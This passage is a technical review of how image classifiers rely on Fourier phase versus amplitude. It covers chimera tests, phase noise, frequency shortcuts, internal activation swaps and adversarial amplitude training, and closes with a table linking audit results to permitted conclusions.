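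If the benefit came from ignoring amplitude, it should be largest for corruptions that mainly change amplitudes. For ImageNet, this is partly true. The score improved from 79 to 57 for low contrast, which weakens all the waves but doesn't change their phases, and from 75 to 49 for fog. It improved much less for corruptions that move edges, from 91 to 83 for elastic warping and from 90 to 84 for glass blur, which jumbles nearby pixels. For zoom blur, which overlays magnified copies of the picture, the score stayed at 80.

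Noise doesn't fit this pattern, since it changes phases as much as amplitudes, yet scores on the three types of noise still improved by 19 to 28 points. A simpler explanation is that a chimera looks like a noisy version of its phase donor, so a network trained on chimeras has also been trained on images that look noisy.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to name both donors of a chimera, then combined the two predictions with adjustable weights. Giving more weight to the prediction for the phase donor improved accuracy, especially on corrupted images. This shows that phase is the better guide to an image's class, even for a convolutional network, but not whether an ordinary network uses phase or amplitude, because this one was trained to report both donors.

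A model trained on chimeras will probably follow the phase donor in an audit, because its training rewarded this. Its follow rate therefore mostly confirms that the training worked. Tests with equalised images, phase noise and cue-conflict images would better show whether the model also relies on phase in other kinds of image.

### More accurate models follow phase more often

In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) exchanged phases among 5,000 ImageNet pictures and tested more than 150 models on the resulting chimeras. They measured how often a model gave a chimera the same label as the intact picture that supplied its phase. The share of matching labels rose with a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tended to be higher for transformers than for convolutional networks.

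The trend is evidence against treating reliance on amplitude as a fixed property of neural networks, but it doesn't necessarily mean that better models prefer phase more strongly. The score counts only answers that match the phase donor, not those that match the amplitude donor. A more accurate model may recognise more of the distorted pictures, so that some answers that would have matched neither donor now match the phase donor, while it follows amplitude as often as before.

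Garity and colleagues also found that models with higher phase scores chose shape more often in cue-conflict images. A chimera's texture, like its shape, comes mainly from the phase donor, so the two tests don't measure the same preference. The correlation could arise because better training improves both scores.

They report that the best models reach only about 50% of human performance at this task. Their paper describes no experiment with people, so the comparison with humans is much less well supported than the ranking of the models.

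A second analysis concerns spatial frequency. Garity and colleagues used three methods that produce a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. They then applied the Fourier transform to the heatmap and calculated its average frequency,

Λ = Σ E(ω) · ω,

where E(ω) is the share of the heatmap's energy at frequency ω. More accurate models had lower values of Λ, and Garity and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on low-frequency features.

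But a model can rely on fine detail and still produce a smooth heatmap. If it recognised a dog by the individual hairs in its fur, the heatmap could mark the whole coat as important, producing a large, even patch with a low average frequency. The heatmap shows where the useful pixels are, not which frequencies in the image the model used. The chimeras can't settle this either, because Garity and colleagues exchanged the phases of all frequencies together. Exchanging the low-frequency and high-frequency phases separately would test the claim directly.

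### Grading distortions by human difficulty

Errors are hard to compare across distortions because, for example, 60 degrees of phase noise and a 5-pixel blur have no common scale. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) solve this by grading each condition by how much it impairs human performance. They reanalysed the 2021 human data and tested 31 models on the same images.

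Their scale starts by converting each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The difficulty of a condition is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on intact images) / standard deviation of the logits on intact images.

This is a standard measure of effect size called Glass's Δ. It divides by the spread on intact images alone, which puts every distortion on the same scale. On intact images, the logits had a mean of 2.14, equivalent to about 89% correct, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If people were 60% correct in some condition, the logit would be 0.41 and Δ would be (0.41 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −6. Guessing among 16 categories would give a Δ of about −17.

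Xu and colleagues divide the conditions into four groups, called reference, near, far and extreme. Phase noise of 30 degrees did not change people's accuracy significantly, but 60 degrees and amplitude equalisation did. The published significance tests allow a rough estimate of accuracy at higher noise levels. If each test pooled the 640 answers at its level, people were about 39% correct at 120 degrees and 10 or 11% correct at 150 and 180 degrees. The last two figures are still above the 6% expected from guessing. In this task, too, people could therefore get a little information from images with completely random phases, though it may have come from mean brightness and contrast rather than the rest of the amplitude spectrum.

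Xu and colleagues compared models with people by averaging error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers choose the same wrong category, beyond chance, on images they both get wrong. They then divided the model's agreement with people by the agreement among people. If two people typically scored 0.5 with each other and a model scored 0.3 with people, the model's ratio would be 0.6.

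The models formed three groups: vision-language models (versions of CLIP and the similar model BLIP), convolutional networks, and transformers. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The table shows how the groups ranked.

| Difficulty for people | Most humanlike errors | Least humanlike errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Transformers |
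| Far | Vision-language models and transformers | Convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and statistical comparisons agree with the table. No model came close to the level of agreement among people.

The reversal is a good reason not to average over noise levels. A convolutional network can seem more humanlike than a transformer when images are slightly distorted and less humanlike when they are badly distorted. Architecture may not be the cause of the difference. CLIP had far more training data than the convolutional networks, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

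The rankings combine many distortions. On the images with equalised amplitudes alone, all three groups of models made similarly humanlike mistakes, often choosing the same wrong category as people. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary networks can classify images without amplitude differences, and it suggests that people and models misread the remaining cues in some of the same ways.

With strong phase noise, vision-language models had especially high misclassification agreement with people, while convolutional networks had very little. The reason for shared errors depends on the strength of the noise. At 120 degrees, enough of the edges remain for a model and a person to mistake the same fragment for part of another object. At 150 degrees and above, a shared wrong answer is more likely to come from the amplitudes, for example if both mistake a picture with mostly horizontal structure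 for a boat. Xu and colleagues put only conditions in which people were at chance into the "extreme" group, so even fully scrambled images would count as "far". Agreement in the far group is therefore not by itself evidence that models and people use the same edges.

CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022) are not chat models. Chat models add a language model that interprets the question and writes the answer, which can change how they use visual information. Gavrikov and colleagues found, using cue-conflict images, that the wording of the prompt matters too. A chat model may therefore treat phase and amplitude differently from CLIP, even if it uses CLIP to process images.

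## When the audit gives the wrong verdict

An auditor can make the images correctly, score the answers fairly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Ordinary networks recognise most equalised images, so differences in amplitude can't be their main cue. Yet *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a paper on classifying satellite and aerial images, states as a general fact that convolutional networks depend disproportionately on amplitude. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, generalise in much the same way from a single chimera, the revolver that a network classified as a jigsaw puzzle.

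### Sensitivity and reliance

The revolver shows that the network was sensitive to amplitude, because its answer changed when the amplitudes did. Whether it relied on amplitude is a separate question. A model relies on a cue if its accuracy on ordinary images falls once the cue no longer distinguishes the classes. An auditor can measure the two properties as

sensitivity = share of answers that change when the cue changes

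reliance = accuracy on intact images − accuracy when the cue is the same for every class.

The first formula doesn't involve the correct answer, so a model can be highly sensitive to a property that carries no information about the class. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of intact images and 88% of equalised ones, but names the phase donor's class for only 60% of chimeras. Exchanging amplitudes disrupts many of its answers, but removing the amplitude differences lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. The model is sensitive to amplitude but hardly relies on it. Even that drop may overstate its reliance, since equalisation also distorts the images slightly.

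An audit can also miss a model's reliance on one cue if the model can use another instead. A model that can recognise a zebra from either its amplitudes or its outline loses little accuracy when the auditor removes only one of them. Suppressing two cues at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did, helps reveal this reliance. Their networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. For amplitude and phase, the auditor can add the same phase noise to original and equalised images. If equalisation lowers accuracy by 2 points without noise and by 15 points with it, the model probably falls back on amplitude when the edges weaken.

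### Cues that people overlook

The phase donor's class usually counts as the right answer for a chimera because that is what people see. When a model names the amplitude donor's class instead, the auditor may conclude that it recognised nothing. That conclusion may be wrong, because the chimera also contains the amplitude donor's amplitudes, and some of them may identify a class even though people can't see them.

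In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each of eight CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32 pixels, into a low-frequency version with waves of up to 12 cycles per image and a high-frequency version with the remaining waves. To people, the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency version is barely visible. A ResNet-18 network correctly classified the originals and the high-frequency versions but misclassified the low-frequency ones. The waves above the cutoff make up 57% of the frequencies but, if power falls as 1/frequency², only about 12% of the variance in brightness.

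These eight photographs were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how common the effect is. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on intact photographs. With the cutoff at 12, the low-frequency network scored 75.2% and the high-frequency network scored 10.0%, which is chance. The researchers conclude that low frequencies generalise much better. But the high-frequency network may have failed because it had never seen the strong low-frequency waves in intact photographs. Testing it on new high-frequency images would have shown whether it had learned anything useful.

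*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes a similar case, in which removing the frequencies that most influenced a network's answer left a picture that people could hardly tell from the original.

An auditor can't reliably judge by eye whether two sets of images match. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) discusses networks that distinguish real photographs from pictures made by StyleGAN, an image generator. The two kinds of picture differ at high frequencies in ways people can hardly see. An auditor who only looked through the two sets might consider them matched and then attribute the network's success to some visible feature.

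These results concern high frequencies in general, so they don't separate the effects of amplitude and phase. High frequencies also contain both fine texture and the sharpest parts of edges. To test whether a model uses fine amplitude differences or fine edges, the auditor can make one set of images by exchanging only the amplitudes above a cutoff frequency, and another by randomising only the phases above it. A model that uses fine amplitude differences should fail mainly on the first set, and one that uses fine edges should fail mainly on the second. People should view both sets at more than one size, because enlarging an image can make its fine detail visible.

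### Frequency shortcuts

A model can recognise some classes from very few frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a search for such frequency shortcuts that is fast enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The program divides the spectrum into large blocks, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures how well a network recognises a class from the remaining frequencies. After many random selections, it takes the best ones and repeats the process inside them with smaller blocks. Six rounds leave 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies.

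ResNet-18 recognised 94% of "window screen" images when they were filtered to keep about 5% of their frequencies, but only 66% when they were intact. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the filtered images were enough to recognise 98% of Siamese cats and 90% of oxen, but only 26% of golden retrievers and no wagons.

The filter keeps both the amplitudes and the phases of the selected waves, so the experiment doesn't show that the network recognises window screens by their amplitudes. The score is also a true positive rate, which ignores false alarms. The search selects the frequencies that make the network most likely to classify images of window screens correctly, and those frequencies might give any picture a mesh-like pattern. To check for this, the auditor should apply the same filter to images from other classes and count how often the network labels them "window screen".

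Even when an audit finds a real shortcut, it shows only that a few frequencies are enough, not that the model depends on them. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio make this point with CCT, a compact transformer that also uses convolutions. Of the four models they tested, CCT had the strongest tendency towards shortcuts. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on intact images (80.6% against 80.1%) but more accurate on corrupted ones (57.7% against 48.9%), so it must have learned other useful features too.

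The frequencies identified as a shortcut can also vary between searches. In five searches for aeroplane shortcuts in CIFAR-10, the program selected frequencies that produced stripes in different directions. The best test of whether a model needs a shortcut is to use images that lack it. In photographs, the models did better on classes with shortcuts than on classes without them. The reverse was true for cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of the objects, which mostly lack the original texture.

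### Distortions that models have never met

Human performance can also be too high a standard for a network. People have seen objects through rain, dirty windows and bad printing, whereas a network may have seen only clean photographs. If its accuracy falls sharply under phase noise, the auditor may conclude that it can't use the edges that remain. But the network may extract useful information from those edges and still be unable to turn it into the right label.

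In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested for this possibility with drawings of everyday objects whose outlines they had broken into dots or short lines. Fifty people saw each drawing for 200 milliseconds, then chose among 12 categories. With 35% of the fragments left, people were right about half the time. Most models that answered with their original labels scored close to chance (8.3%).

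The researchers then kept each network's features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer, and trained a new readout, a simple linear classifier, to predict one of the 12 categories from them. They used only 120 broken drawings for each level of fragmentation. The formulas they fitted to the results give the following average accuracies.

| Fragments present | People | Models with original labels | Models with a new readout |
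|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

When all the fragments are present, the new readout closes a little under half of the gap between models and people. This comparison is rough because the two groups of models were not identical, but it suggests that some of the apparent failure to detect contours came from the original readout. The rest of the gap is harder to explain by unfamiliar labels alone. Models trained on more images did considerably better (r = 0.81), and GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without any new training.

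An auditor can use the same check for phase noise. If a new readout restores the accuracy, the features still contain the information needed to classify the images, and the original failure is only weak evidence that the model relies on edges. But the new readout could learn to use amplitude, even if the original model never did. The auditor should therefore train and test it on noisy images with equalised amplitudes, using different photographs for training and testing.

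### Swapping phase inside the network

Chimeras raise the same problem because they are unlike anything in the networks' training. When Yıldırım exchanged the spectra of raw images, only about 14% of the answers moved to the phase donor's class. That low share could reflect the unfamiliar images rather than little use of phase. The main experiment avoids unusual pictures by having the network process two intact images, A and B, and combining the results partway through.

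A network's internal signals, or activations, are ordinary numbers in most models. Each has a size and a sign, and Yıldırım treats the sign as its phase, because a number on the real line can only point in one of two directions. The combined activation is

h_new = |h_A| · sign(h_B).

The network then computes its answer from these values. One of the four models, PRISM2D, uses complex numbers, so Yıldırım could swap their angles directly. GFNet uses real numbers but filters them with a Fourier transform. The table shows the results for the last block of each network.

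| Model | Accuracy on intact images | What the swap took from image B | Answers matching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D | about 78% | Angles of complex activations | 76% |
| GFNet | about 78% | Signs | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | Signs, before the ReLU step | 88% |
| Vision transformer | about 93% | Signs | 91% |

All four rates are close to the models' accuracy on intact images, so they could not have been much higher. The 14% for raw images applies to PRISM2D and GFNet, so the fair comparison is with their 75% and 76%.

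ResNet-50 at first seemed to be an exception, because swapping signs between its blocks did almost nothing. Each block ends with a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so there are no negative signs left to swap. When Yıldırım made the swap just before the ReLU in the late blocks, up to 88% of answers followed B.

After the ReLU, an activation in the combined state is |h_A| if h_B was positive and zero if h_B was negative, so the swap transfers B's pattern of active and inactive units. That pattern records which features the network found in B, which is probably why the answer follows it.

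### Controls on the internal swap

If all images had nearly the same activation sizes in late layers, combining A's sizes with B's signs would trivially recreate B. Yıldırım found that the sizes did vary, with a correlation of about 0.6 between images. Replacing them with the average over a batch of images barely changed the accuracy of PRISM2D, GFNet or the vision transformer, while randomising the phases reduced it to about 2% (chance was 1%). Averaging the sizes in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy almost to chance, because the sizes hold the information after the ReLU.

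Another control measured how similar the combined state was to B's original state. The product of each pair of activations is |h_A| · sign(h_B) · h_B, which equals |h_A| · |h_B|. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, is therefore

cos(h_new, h_B) = cos(|h_A|, |h_B|).

Yıldırım measured values of 0.7 to 0.8 and notes that they are high partly because sizes can't be negative. Even if the activations of A and B were independent and followed a bell curve around zero, the similarity to B would be 2/π, or 0.64, and for complex activations it would be π/4, or 0.79. The similarity to A would be zero on average, because half of the signs would be wrong. A final layer that adds up weighted activations would then tend to favour B, whatever the network had extracted from the image.

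Yıldırım gives more weight to the answers than to this similarity. In a control where a third image, C, supplied the phases instead of B, most answers named C's class. Oddly, 12% of GFNet's answers still named B's class, although the combined state contained nothing from B and chance was 1%.

### Why an activation's sign is not an image's phase

The most serious limitation of the internal study is that the sign of an activation is different from the phase of an image. A network whose first step computes an image's amplitude spectrum and discards the phases couldn't use image phase, but its later activations would still have signs, and swapping them would still change the answer. A high follow rate inside a network is therefore no evidence that the model uses edges.

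Moving a cat across the frame changes the image's Fourier phases, but an activation that responds to cats anywhere in the frame can keep the same sign.

One of Yıldırım's tests comes closer to the original question because it exchanges phases that describe where features are. It takes the Fourier transform of the map showing where a feature occurs, then exchanges the phases between images. In ResNet-50, about 70% of answers followed the phase donor when the exchange was made near the second block, but the rate dropped in later blocks. Just before its final layer, the network averages each feature over all positions, which discards information about where the feature occurs. Exchanging only these averages moved 93% of the answers, as many as the network's accuracy allowed.

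PRISM2D and GFNet were trained on about 127,000 images in 100 classes, while the other two models were trained on all of ImageNet, so differences in their results may not come from their designs. Yıldırım acknowledges this, and also that "phase" has several meanings across the experiments.

The low rate for raw images may still result from the model's unfamiliarity with chimeras. To find out, the auditor needs to test chimeras whose amplitude and phase come from different images of the same class, try a new readout, and measure how often the model's answer matches neither donor image. Swapping activations can't replace these tests, because it doesn't exchange the amplitude and phase of the images themselves.

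### Passing after practice

A model trained on chimeras will usually classify them by the image that supplied the phase, and networks trained on a distortion can outperform people at recognising images distorted that way. An auditor who doesn't know about the training may conclude from a high score that the model recognises objects by their contours, when it may only have learned to handle that kind of image.

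*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* provides a test harder to pass in this way. An image generator makes 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures contain the same pieces, so local texture can't distinguish them. A model gets credit only if it recognises both animals. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed for about 1% of pairs.

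BagNets, which can't use any arrangement larger than a small window, scored between 1 and 6%, so matching the seams between pieces is not enough to score well. ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two vision transformers had the same size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, which learned from images and text, scored 78%.

Adversarial training and training on stylised pictures both made networks choose shape much more often in cue-conflict images but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. Both make texture less useful, and a network can respond by using texture less without getting better at combining parts.

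The phase-exchange score of Garity and colleagues correlated with the anagram score at r = 0.73 across 86 models, and with the cue-conflict score at r = 0.52. A model that follows phase is therefore more likely to be good at combining parts. The correlation can't show that a particular model is good at this, especially if its training included chimeras, and a generally better model may do well on both the phase-exchange and anagram tests.

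Training on one kind of image sometimes helps a model with others. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that models trained on broken outlines classified images by shape rather than texture more often than models trained specifically to use shape. But they also cite an earlier study by Funke and colleagues, who fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell open contours from closed ones. The network did well on the kind of drawing it was trained on and very badly on others. An auditor therefore has to test a trained model on new kinds of image before drawing a conclusion about contours.

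A model can also be trained to prefer the frequencies that people use without gaining the other properties that usually accompany that preference. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*, first trained networks to match activity in the human visual system. This made the networks rely less on high frequencies and more on low and middle ones. Earlier work had found that such networks resist adversarial attacks better. Training the frequency preference directly, however, improved neither resistance to attacks nor the similarity between the networks' internal representations and people's.

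### What the training set makes easy to learn

An auditor can test whether a network can learn from phase alone by training it on whitened images, which have flat Fourier amplitudes. Flat amplitudes make phase harder to learn, so a network that performs badly after the usual amount of training may only need more. An auditor who stops there could wrongly conclude that networks are poor at using edges.

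Ricci and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. Throughout training, they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early on, the network did equally well on both, so it was using only amplitude. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches, so it had begun to use phase too. An audit of an early version would give a different result from an audit of the finished network.

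They then trained new networks on three versions of the images: the originals, images with all amplitudes set to one, and images in which the lace had the amplitudes of the cotton. In the last two versions, the classes differed only in phase. Learning started much later with flat amplitudes than with the originals, but it was considerably faster with the cotton's amplitudes than with flat ones. They found the same pattern in tests on CIFAR-100 and when they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes, with every image given the average amplitudes.

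The strong low-frequency waves therefore helped the networks learn, although they were equally strong in both classes. Ricci and colleagues explain this with a simpler task. One class is random noise. For the other, they take similar noise and alter the phase of a single wave without changing any pairwise correlations. If an image has N pixels, a network's random starting weights overlap with the altered wave by about 1/√N. The useful training signal depends on the fourth power of this overlap, so it is only about 1/N².

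Ricci and colleagues prove that with flat amplitudes, a simple network that sees each example once needs on the order of N³ examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N is 256 and N³ is about 17 million. If the altered wave is among the strong ones in a natural spectrum, the signal can grow by a factor of about N, to 1/N. They argue, though without a complete proof, that the number of examples needed then grows only slightly faster than N. These formulas describe growth for large images, so they don't predict exact numbers.

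Poor learning from whitened images is weak evidence that a network needs amplitude to tell the classes apart. A better test is to train it on images whose amplitudes are natural but the same for every class. If the network then learns well, it needed the strong waves but not the differences in amplitude between classes.

What the photographs show also matters. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of aerial images, reducing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all of them. Fields and housing estates have typical textures but no typical outline, so a model for aerial images may depend on texture more than a model for everyday photographs does. This is relevant to *PhaseCLIP*'s subject, but it doesn't support the claim about amplitude, because most textures also depend on phase. In everyday photographs, photographers' habits, such as blurring the background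 behind an animal, can create a cue that has little to do with the object.

The choice of test photographs can favour some models. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues selected the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. This excludes unclear photographs, but it may also favour objects with the cues that a ResNet-50 handles well.

### Training on adversarial amplitudes

Tan and colleagues studied whether training on altered amplitudes could protect networks against adversarial attacks, which change every pixel slightly in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse. They attacked an image and swapped amplitudes between the attacked and original versions, producing one image with attacked amplitudes and original phases and another with original amplitudes and attacked phases. They then trained networks on intact images together with one of these two kinds of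 mixed image.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training used the one-step attack. The many-step attack has the same limit on how much a pixel can change but adjusts the image 20 times.

| Training images | Intact | One-step attack | Many-step attack | Most severe ordinary corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact only | 94.8% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Chimeras, by Chen and colleagues' method | 94.6% | 66.2% | 0.3% | 85.9% |
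| Intact and attacked | 93.3% | 87.4% | 3.4% | 83.7% |
| Intact and attacked amplitudes | 92.8% | 78.5% | 30.6% | 84.9% |
| Intact and attacked phases | 89.1% | 69.8% | 33.5% | 82.9% |

The network in the third row, which was trained on attacked images, had 87.4% accuracy against the attack used in training and 3.4% against the many-step version. An auditor who used only the training attack would have considered the network robust.

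Training on attacked amplitudes protected the network well against both attacks and corruption. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the meaningful content of the unchanged phases. However, training on attacked phases protected slightly better against the many-step attack, both in this network and in the two others they tested. If the benefit came only from learning to rely on phase, training on altered phases should not have worked so well.

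Another explanation is that both exchanges weaken the attack. A small attack, like weak noise, changes both amplitudes and phases. If the two changes are about equally large, each has half of the attack's energy, or 71% of its size. Training on only the attacked amplitudes or only the attacked phases would then resemble training on a weaker attack. Training on the whole attack, shrunk to 71% of its size, would test this.

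Attack size is probably only part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues report that with stronger attacks in training, the networks trained on attacked phases became robust only to the attack they had trained on, while those trained on attacked amplitudes avoided this problem. Training on attacked amplitudes can therefore be useful, even though its success doesn't show that the original network relied on amplitude.

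### The amplitude and phase of an outline

Some studies use "amplitude" and "phase" for a different transform. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* (Baker, Wilder and Elder, 2024) applies the terms to the outlines of animal silhouettes. An auditor who reads that transformers can use amplitude without phase might mistake this for evidence about the amplitude spectrum of images.

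In a common version of this method, a program follows an outline once around and records T points. It writes each point as a complex number, z(t) = x(t) + iy(t), and calculates

Z(k) = Σₜ z(t) exp(−2πikt/T).

Components with small |k| describe the outline's broad shape, and those with large |k| describe small bumps. The amplitude of Z(k) gives the component's strength, and its phase helps determine where its bends fall along the outline.

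Randomising the phases of the outline's Fourier transform produces a strange shape, but the silhouette keeps a sharp border between black and white. Randomising the phases of the whole image would destroy that border. Because the silhouette's shape has changed, its image usually has a different amplitude spectrum too. Moving the silhouette within the frame changes many of the image's phases, but in the outline's transform it changes only Z(0), which gives the average position.

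Baker and colleagues asked 68 people and three networks to sort silhouettes into nine kinds of animal. In one condition, they removed all outline components above a cutoff frequency, which left smooth shapes. In another, they kept the amplitudes of those components but randomised their phases. People did slightly worse with the randomised outlines than with the smooth ones, while the networks did significantly better.

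This could mean that the networks used the outline amplitudes, or that the smooth shapes were unfamiliar to them. To find out, the researchers made a third set with random phases and typical amplitudes that contained no information about the animal. The networks did better on these than on the smooth shapes, so unfamiliarity explained part of their difficulty. But the two transformers, ViT and Swin, still did worse than with the original amplitudes. They must therefore have used some information in the outline amplitudes, which is different from using the amplitudes of the image.

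### From results to conclusions

The table lists the results an auditor is most likely to get, the conclusion each allows, and the test to run next. It applies to files that have passed the checks on amplitude, phase and contrast.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| At chance on fully scrambled images, near normal on equalised ones | The model needs something that depends on phase and relies little on amplitude differences | Anagrams or texturised images, to separate contours from texture |
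| Well above chance on fully scrambled images | Amplitude, mean brightness or contrast is enough for some of these images | Repeat with equal means and contrasts, then equalise the amplitudes to see whether the model needs them |
| Often follows the amplitude donor, but does well on equalised images | The model is sensitive to amplitude but relies on it little | Use amplitude donors from the same class |
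| Most chimeras match neither donor | None about which cue the model prefers | Train a new readout, or exchange only part of the spectrum |
| Almost always follows the phase donor, but loses accuracy on equalised images | Phase wins in a conflict; the loss may come from distortion or from missing amplitude cues | Compare same-class and other-class amplitude donors with equal distortion |
| Equalisation does little harm alone but much more under phase noise | The model may use amplitude as a reserve cue | Repeat at several noise widths and check that the two kinds of distortion don't simply add up |
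| Fails under phase noise, but a new readout restores accuracy | The features still contain useful information about the class | Train and test the readout on noisy, equalised images |
| Fails under phase noise, even with a new readout | A simple readout can't find the class in the features of these images; the model may still use edges in intact ones | Try milder noise and fine-tune a copy of the whole network |
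| The answer changes although people see no difference | The model is sensitive to something people overlook | Change high-frequency amplitudes and phases separately |
| A few frequencies are enough for one class | Those waves are sufficient, with their phases included | Apply the same filter to other classes, then remove those waves from intact images |
| High score after training on similar images | The training worked for this kind of image | Use a distortion that was not in the training, and anagrams |
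| Slow learning from whitened images | Flat amplitudes make this task harder to learn | Train on natural amplitudes that are the same for every class |
| Swapping the signs of activations changes the answer | Those signs help determine the model's answer | Return to altered images, since activations can't show which image cue produced them |
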